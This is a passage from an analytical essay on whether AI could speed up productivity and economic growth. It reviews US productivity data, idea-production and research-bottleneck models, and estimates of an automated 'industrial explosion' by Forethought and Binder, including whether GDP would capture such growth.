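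The 2.5 points come mainly from the software industry. Its TFP grew 2.1 points a year faster than that of American business as a whole from 2012 to 2017, and 4.7 points faster from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the change to generative AI, which is generous, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. They then apply the same gain to research, design and marketing. The gain could be much smaller in manufacturing research, because software engineers can test a change in seconds, while a process engineer may have to wait weeks for wafers.

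If AI sped up only a part of this work equal to 5% of the economy, their method would give a gain of about 0.3 points a year. Unlike the savings in task accounting, this gain would last as long as AI kept upstream productivity growing faster than before.

### What US productivity figures show so far

US labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to the economist Chad Syverson in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, August 2026). He says total factor productivity (TFP) shows the same pattern. If the faster growth continues for a decade, GDP per person will be about 7% higher than it would have been at the old rate. Productivity grew even faster from 1995 to 2004, at nearly 3% a year.

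AI probably didn't start the acceleration, which began when investment in AI was still small. The timing better fits the unusually high rates at which people changed jobs and started businesses as the pandemic ended. But AI could be contributing now.

To test this, Syverson compares sectors, multiplying each one's productivity growth by its share of hours worked (the usual kind of weight for labour productivity). Productivity growth sped up more in sectors that use more AI, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because it uses little AI but its growth sped up a lot. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, although Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit.

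The figures may also miss some of the benefit. When a company pays staff to redesign its operations around AI, national accounts record their wages as a cost but usually don't count the new way of working as an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a national counterpart to the J-curve in American plants. Syverson's earlier research with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggests that the low phase can last more than a decade. Slow measured growth during that phase is weak evidence that AI isn't raising productivity, but this also makes the theory hard to disprove until the phase ends.

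Other economists interpret the same acceleration differently. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that AI began to deliver gains in 2025, when productivity growth doubled. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the acceleration since 2017 to software, although much of that software has little to do with AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. CSIS argues in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment.

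AI's clearest effect on the economy so far has come from companies' spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment, and it comes from extra demand rather than higher productivity. Furman thinks AI is also starting to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves any such gains out of the estimate.

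Faster factory trials could already be raising productivity growth without a visible effect on these national figures. If AI had raised productivity growth in manufacturing from 1% to 3% a year, it would have added 0.2 points to national growth, which could easily go unnoticed within the 0.7-point acceleration. A rise to 10% would have added 0.9 points, more than the whole acceleration, so American factories are very unlikely to be improving that fast yet.

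## Growth models in which faster improvement feeds on itself

In growth accounting, a sector that improves quickly adds less and less to total growth as its goods get cheaper. Growth could speed up instead if each improvement made the next one arrive sooner. This could happen if AI did the research that leads to better technology, including better AI, or if machines built more machines without needing more workers. Both loops need AI that does far more than optimise production processes, but faster optimisation could strengthen them.

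### AI researchers and harder ideas

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy describes a feedback loop that sped up growth for most of the last 10,000 years. Better ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when families began having fewer children as they got richer, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since. If AI could replace people in production and research, extra output could pay for more AI researchers, and the loop would start again.

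The economist Anton Korinek warns against extrapolating such patterns in *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of that report. Korinek's example is that someone who extrapolated body size from the rise of the dinosaurs would have predicted animals tall enough to grab the Moon.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe research with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^φ

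A is TFP, I is research input and c is a constant. If λ is below one, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A positive φ means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

For growth to stay steady, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^φ, where I is research input and A is TFP. TFP therefore grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of research input. Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/φ of about 0.32 for the US economy, so if research input grows by 4% a year, TFP grows by about 1.3%.

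A one-time tenfold rise in research input eventually multiplies TFP by 10^0.32, or about 2.1. Muth's search model with k = 3 gives almost the same limit, 2.15, for a plant that permanently runs ten times as many trials. Neither change permanently raises productivity growth.

AI systems doing research could do more than this because their number can keep growing. If research input grew by 50% a year, TFP growth would eventually reach about 14% a year, even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the same rate as before. The number of human researchers can't keep growing like that. Davidson thinks growth could well stagnate as population growth slows, so AI might have to speed up research just to keep growth at 2%.

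For growth to keep accelerating, the loop also needs increasing returns. Suppose an economy doubles its machines, buildings, AI workers and research input. If AI can do all the work, output doubles, and the extra research eventually raises TFP by 25% (2^0.32). Output is then 2.5 times as high, so the economy can fund the next doubling sooner. Today an economy can multiply its machines but not its workers. With capital earning about 35% of income, doubling the machines raises output by only 27%, and the same extra research brings the total to about 1.6 times the original level. The loop fades because output less than doubles.

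In this model, process improvement is part of A and factory trials are part of I. Faster trials alone would raise I once but would not sustain the feedback loop.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate, partly because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

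### How much automation would be enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that help each other. Better chips make AI research cheaper, better AI speeds up chip research, and both raise output, which pays for more chips and research. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language version by the same economists, long-run growth doubles if AI does 8% of tasks in every sector and becomes explosive at 13%.

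These numbers are low largely because the model uses an elasticity of one between tasks, which leaves out weak links. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and show that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

In the model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns. Using AI to optimise a chip plant would therefore strengthen the feedback loop far more than using it to optimise a steelworks.

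In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. This simulation also leaves out weak links, and its timeline is hard to reconcile with how long chips take to develop. In the earlier example of a chip plant, one generation took 115 weeks, so fewer than three generations in a row would fit into six years. The feedback loop would have to rely almost entirely on better software and on making more of roughly the same chips. Companies have been making more chips, and the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022.

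*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses this timing problem using the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is 0.5, for example, a 10% improvement leads to another 5% in the next development cycle, then 2.5%, and the total never exceeds about 20%. If the ratio is above one, each cycle brings more progress than the last. But once AI does research very quickly, the length of the development cycle limits how fast this can happen. A cycle of software training might take months, while one that needs a new factory takes years.

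More researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. That seems implausible. The objection is weaker for tuning a factory, where many competent engineers could probably find most of the useful ideas.

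### Experiments as a limit on research

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) is the most useful reply to these models. In his model, AI's effect on research depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit total research output.

On average, roughly two-thirds of US research budgets goes on people and one-third on equipment, materials and buildings. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one half, progress per dollar can rise to at most 1/r² times its old rate, where r is the share of the old budget spent on tasks that don't improve. If everything except people's work became infinitely productive, r would be two-thirds and research would go 2.25 times faster.

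Jones also considers the case where AI can improve only half of the non-labour tasks, because better software doesn't improve particle accelerators or centrifuges. The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | All non-labour tasks improve without limit | Only half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25x | 1.44x |
| 25% | 4x | 2.25x |
| 50% | 9x | 4x |
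| 90% | 225x | 18x |

In the bottom row, the equipment that AI can't improve takes up only a sixth of the original budget, but it reduces the gain from 225x to 18x. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones finds that however capable AI is, research can't go ten times faster until AI takes over about half of the human tasks.

In process research, the physical share is probably higher. If machine time, scrap and people on site make up half the cost of improving a factory process, the formula gives a limit of 4x. With the ratio of 0.32 from the idea production function, 4x eventually makes TFP about 56% higher than it would have been. Even 18x makes TFP about 2.5 times as high.

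Jones's formula also assumes that a laboratory can spend the money AI saves on whatever still holds it back, for example by renting a second test line. But money can't shorten a 20-hour incubation or a battery test that runs for months. If AI eliminates half of the time and nobody can shorten the rest, research goes twice as fast, as in Amdahl's law, not four times. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly expect that experiments and clinical trials could hold back scientific productivity for a long time, even where AI is already very good at designing candidates.

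The elasticity of one half comes from an earlier study, co-written by Jones, that compared teams with different mixes of people across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Machines may not follow the same pattern. Jones supports the estimate with an example from economics. A computer does in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence about tools that do one task, but weaker evidence about an AI that could also choose the question, find the data and write up the result.

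Jones points out that much smaller gains would still matter. If TFP growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year and stayed there, living standards would rise about 47-fold in 150 years instead of 15-fold. But the higher rate would be hard to sustain. Jones expects a burst in AI ability to have a larger effect at first than later, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Machines that build machines

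An economy can also grow quickly without any new ideas if it can build its own workers. Let Y be its yearly output after paying for materials, K the value of its machines and buildings, s the share of output it reinvests and δ the share of K that wears out each year. Then

growth rate of K = s × (Y/K) − δ

Suppose $100 of capital produces $40 of output a year, the economy reinvests 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 8 − 5 = 3% a year. If the economy reinvested all its output, capital would grow by 35% a year. Today that growth couldn't last, even if people could live on nothing, because there would be no workers for the extra machines and output per dollar of capital (Y/K) would fall. If robots and AI did all the work, the economy could build workers along with the machines, so Y/K could stay at 0.4.

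In a fully automated economy, a one-time gain in the productivity of machines raises growth for as long as the economy keeps reinvesting and finding materials. If better processes raise output by 10%, $100 of capital produces $44 instead of $40. With full reinvestment, growth then rises from 35% to 39% and stays there even if nobody improves a process again.

Output per hour of human work could rise sharply without any growth in TFP. If technology stands still, output doubles only because the number of robots and machines doubles, and these count as inputs.

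Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how this might begin. Before capable robots are common, AI directs human workers through phones or other sensors, coordinates large projects and uses the data to improve whole factories. The note estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Bringing ordinary workers closer to the best | about 2 |
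| Running ordinary firms like the best | about 3 |
| Office workers moving to manual work | about 2 |
| Total, rounded down from 12 | about 10 |

If this took ten years, physical output would grow by about 26% a year over that period. Growth would then slow, since people can only work so efficiently, so the result would be a huge one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

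The estimate looks too high as a productivity forecast. The third factor comes from moving people between jobs, which produces more goods without making manual workers more productive. The first two factors also overlap, because the best firms probably employ many of the best workers.

The threefold gain from better-run firms is the most doubtful. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving cites US data in which a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, a gain of roughly 15%. Replacing 3 with 1.15 cuts the total from twelvefold to less than fivefold, or to 2.3-fold without the extra manual workers. More output would also take more materials, as the melt shop's doubled use of scrap showed, and often more equipment.

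### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought then estimates how quickly robots could double in number once they can do all physical work. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as their own capital is worth. (The note prints both figures as billions, which is far too small, but the ratio is the same.)

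Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly by assuming that very capable AI managers would cut the time by a factor of two to four, which is itself a guess about process improvement.

A second method is to calculate how soon a robot pays for itself. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as a person, does the work of six people. If each earns $40,000 a year, the robot produces $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots means building new factories, not just renting space in existing ones. Forethought thinks this lengthens the time to one or two years, and that cheap AI engineers then shorten it to about one. The note is inconsistent, though, because its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

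Learning could make each doubling in the number of robots faster than the last. If robots cost half as much to make, the same output buys twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Based on cost records from other industries, Forethought expects the cost to halve after one to five doublings in the number of robots. For the whole economy, it estimates three doublings.

With three, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, five doublings take 3.3 years instead of five. An endless series would take less than five years, but physical limits would intervene first. Forethought suggests that doublings might eventually take days or weeks, based on how quickly fruit fly and rat populations can double.

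The figure of three is roughly the reciprocal of the 0.32 in the idea production function. It describes how TFP responds to research, not how a product's cost responds to production. Experience explained only part of the fall in costs in wartime factories, so robot makers can't count on their costs falling just because they make more robots.

### Doubling every year with today's technology

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate that doesn't depend on any of this learning. Binder assumes that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do all human work at a competitive price, and that no other technology improves. He then uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. This method has a good record in ordinary conditions. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used such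 tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

For an economy that reinvests everything, the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output and g is the growth rate. A records the goods that industries use up (such as the ore in steel), D the equipment they have to replace, and B the equipment they need for each unit of yearly output. Binder calculates the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, and what that rate is. The idea is the same as in the formula with K, except that no industry can grow faster than its suppliers for long.

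The technical version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 sectors and adds the obstacles one at a time. The table shows the resulting growth rates converted into doubling times.

| Obstacles included so far | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| None, and labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
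| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and installing equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row has the biggest effect, but it still gives growth of 26% to 38% a year, roughly the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Some of the results depend more on the assumptions than the essay suggests. Binder writes in the essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate. But in the technical version, making robots ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 for plants that run as they do today.

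Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth. Machinery would have to rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

A simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the slow start. The old economy invests a fixed share of its output in an automated sector, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. Suppose the share is a tenth, $100 of capital produces $40 a year, and the automated sector doubles every 14 months. Its output then takes 4.7 years to match the old economy's. Doubling the share to a fifth shortens this only to 3.6 years.

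### What better processes would add

Binder's economy can double every year or so even if technology stays fixed, so faster process improvement isn't what starts the explosion. In his series, he estimates that better use of existing methods could shorten the doubling time to four to eight months.

Bringing average plants up to the standard of good ones adds only modestly to growth. Some good plants are better because they use less labour, and that advantage is worth little once robots make labour cheap. Binder is most confident about the saving from factories without people, which could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Owners could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, but the size of that gain is much less certain.

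Many past improvements in production would slow the growth of an automated economy. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of an automated US economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers mostly replaced workers with more machinery. An old steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and a lot of equipment. To make a factory suit fast growth, AI would therefore have to raise output per machine and per ton of material rather than per worker.

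Delays also limit the growth that better processes can produce. If new equipment takes τ years to start working, the growth rate falls from κ to the g that solves g = κ × e^(−gτ). The table uses a no-delay rate of κ = 0.8 a year and ignores wear on equipment.

| Delay before new equipment works | Doubling time | Doubling time if each machine makes twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
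| Six months | 14 months | 8 months |
| Two years | 22 months | 15 months |

With a two-year delay, doubling every machine's output cuts the doubling time by less than a third. Cutting the delay to six months without improving the machines shortens the doubling time slightly more. Faster construction and commissioning would therefore be among the most valuable process improvements in such an economy.

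Making everything smaller would be a more radical change. An engineer who commented on the series calculated that a machine shop one-fifth the normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most processes go faster over shorter distances. He noted some exceptions, such as ovens and electric motors. The calculation is rough, but it shows that the four to eight months isn't a physical limit.

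### Can robots do all the work?

All these estimates of machines building machines depend on automating physical work, and robots are still far from doing all of it. Binder reports that by August 2026 language models could run robot arms and fly drones, and that robots trained on recordings of human operators could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A mine or a steelworks also needs people who can find a leak, free a jammed conveyor or replace a bearing in an awkward place. Binder says current AI isn't close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job.

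He argues that the robots' bodies aren't the main obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it. An AI that could do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would already be able to reason about space and movement well enough to control a robot. The argument is plausible, but remote-controlled arms have mostly been used where people can't safely go, and there it hardly matters if they are slow and expensive.

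A robot's price matters less than its ability. The robot maker Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if it worked at half a person's speed and was out of service half the time, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

Growth could be very fast before automation is complete. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold (a little over four doublings) before workers ran out, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. If people had to do a quarter of the tasks, the limit would be fourfold, or two doublings. The real limits would be lower, because some freed workers couldn't do the remaining jobs.

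### Would owners keep reinvesting?

Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Americans, however, consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, an automated economy that reinvested only a fifth of its output would double about every four years, or more slowly if that fifth also had to replace worn-out equipment.

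One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that the owners of the machines could spend the output on arms races or on remaking the world to fit an ideology. Binder expects competition to have a similar effect, since a country that consumes more would soon fall behind one that reinvests. This might well keep the factories growing, but people would be better off only to the extent that the economy eventually made things they wanted.

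Building very quickly also costs more. Forethought notes that companies would have to build factories in weeks instead of a year or two to double the number of robots in five months. Readers of Binder's series also disputed whether the most advanced chip plants could expand fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that plants can make up for long lead times by expanding more. A reader objected that spending more may not speed up such a complicated industry. Averages across hundreds of sectors could easily hide a shortage like this, and Binder agreed that he hadn't studied it in detail.

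Minerals look like less of a problem, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. Oil is the exception, because building four times as much capital would use up most of the world's reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

### Politics

Governments could forbid or delay much of this. Binder, like Davidson, thinks a ban would be hard to maintain because places that allowed the technology would pull ahead. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They give the example of England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

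But filling a region with power stations, mines and factories is harder to hide than copying a spinning machine, and in many Western countries neighbours could object during the permit process. The England example also shows a technology spreading to other countries, not one country growing quickly against its own voters' wishes. If today's richest countries restricted construction and others didn't, explosive growth might happen mostly elsewhere.

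### Whether GDP would record it

GDP counts what people consume and what firms invest in lasting equipment. In his review of Davidson's report, Korinek points out that much of what AI systems use, such as energy and maintenance, would count only as an intermediate input. If AI also drove up the price of energy for everyone else, GDP measured from the human point of view could fall. In his view, one of the central possibilities is that AI takes off while GDP growth hardly increases.

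Korinek imagines two islands that trade with each other. On one, people sell oil and their technology barely changes. On the other, AIs sell services and their technology doubles every year. The people enjoy the services, but these are a small part of what they buy, and energy keeps getting more expensive. Statisticians on the human island record modest growth, while those on the AI island record an economy that nearly doubles every year.

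New robots and factories would count as investment in GDP, but falling prices would shrink their weight. If robot makers account for 2% of GDP, their output doubles every year, and the price of a robot halves each time, robots stay at 2% of GDP and add only about 1.5 percentage points a year to its growth. Binder avoids GDP for this reason and measures physical output instead. An industrial explosion would show up in tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity well before it showed up in the national accounts.
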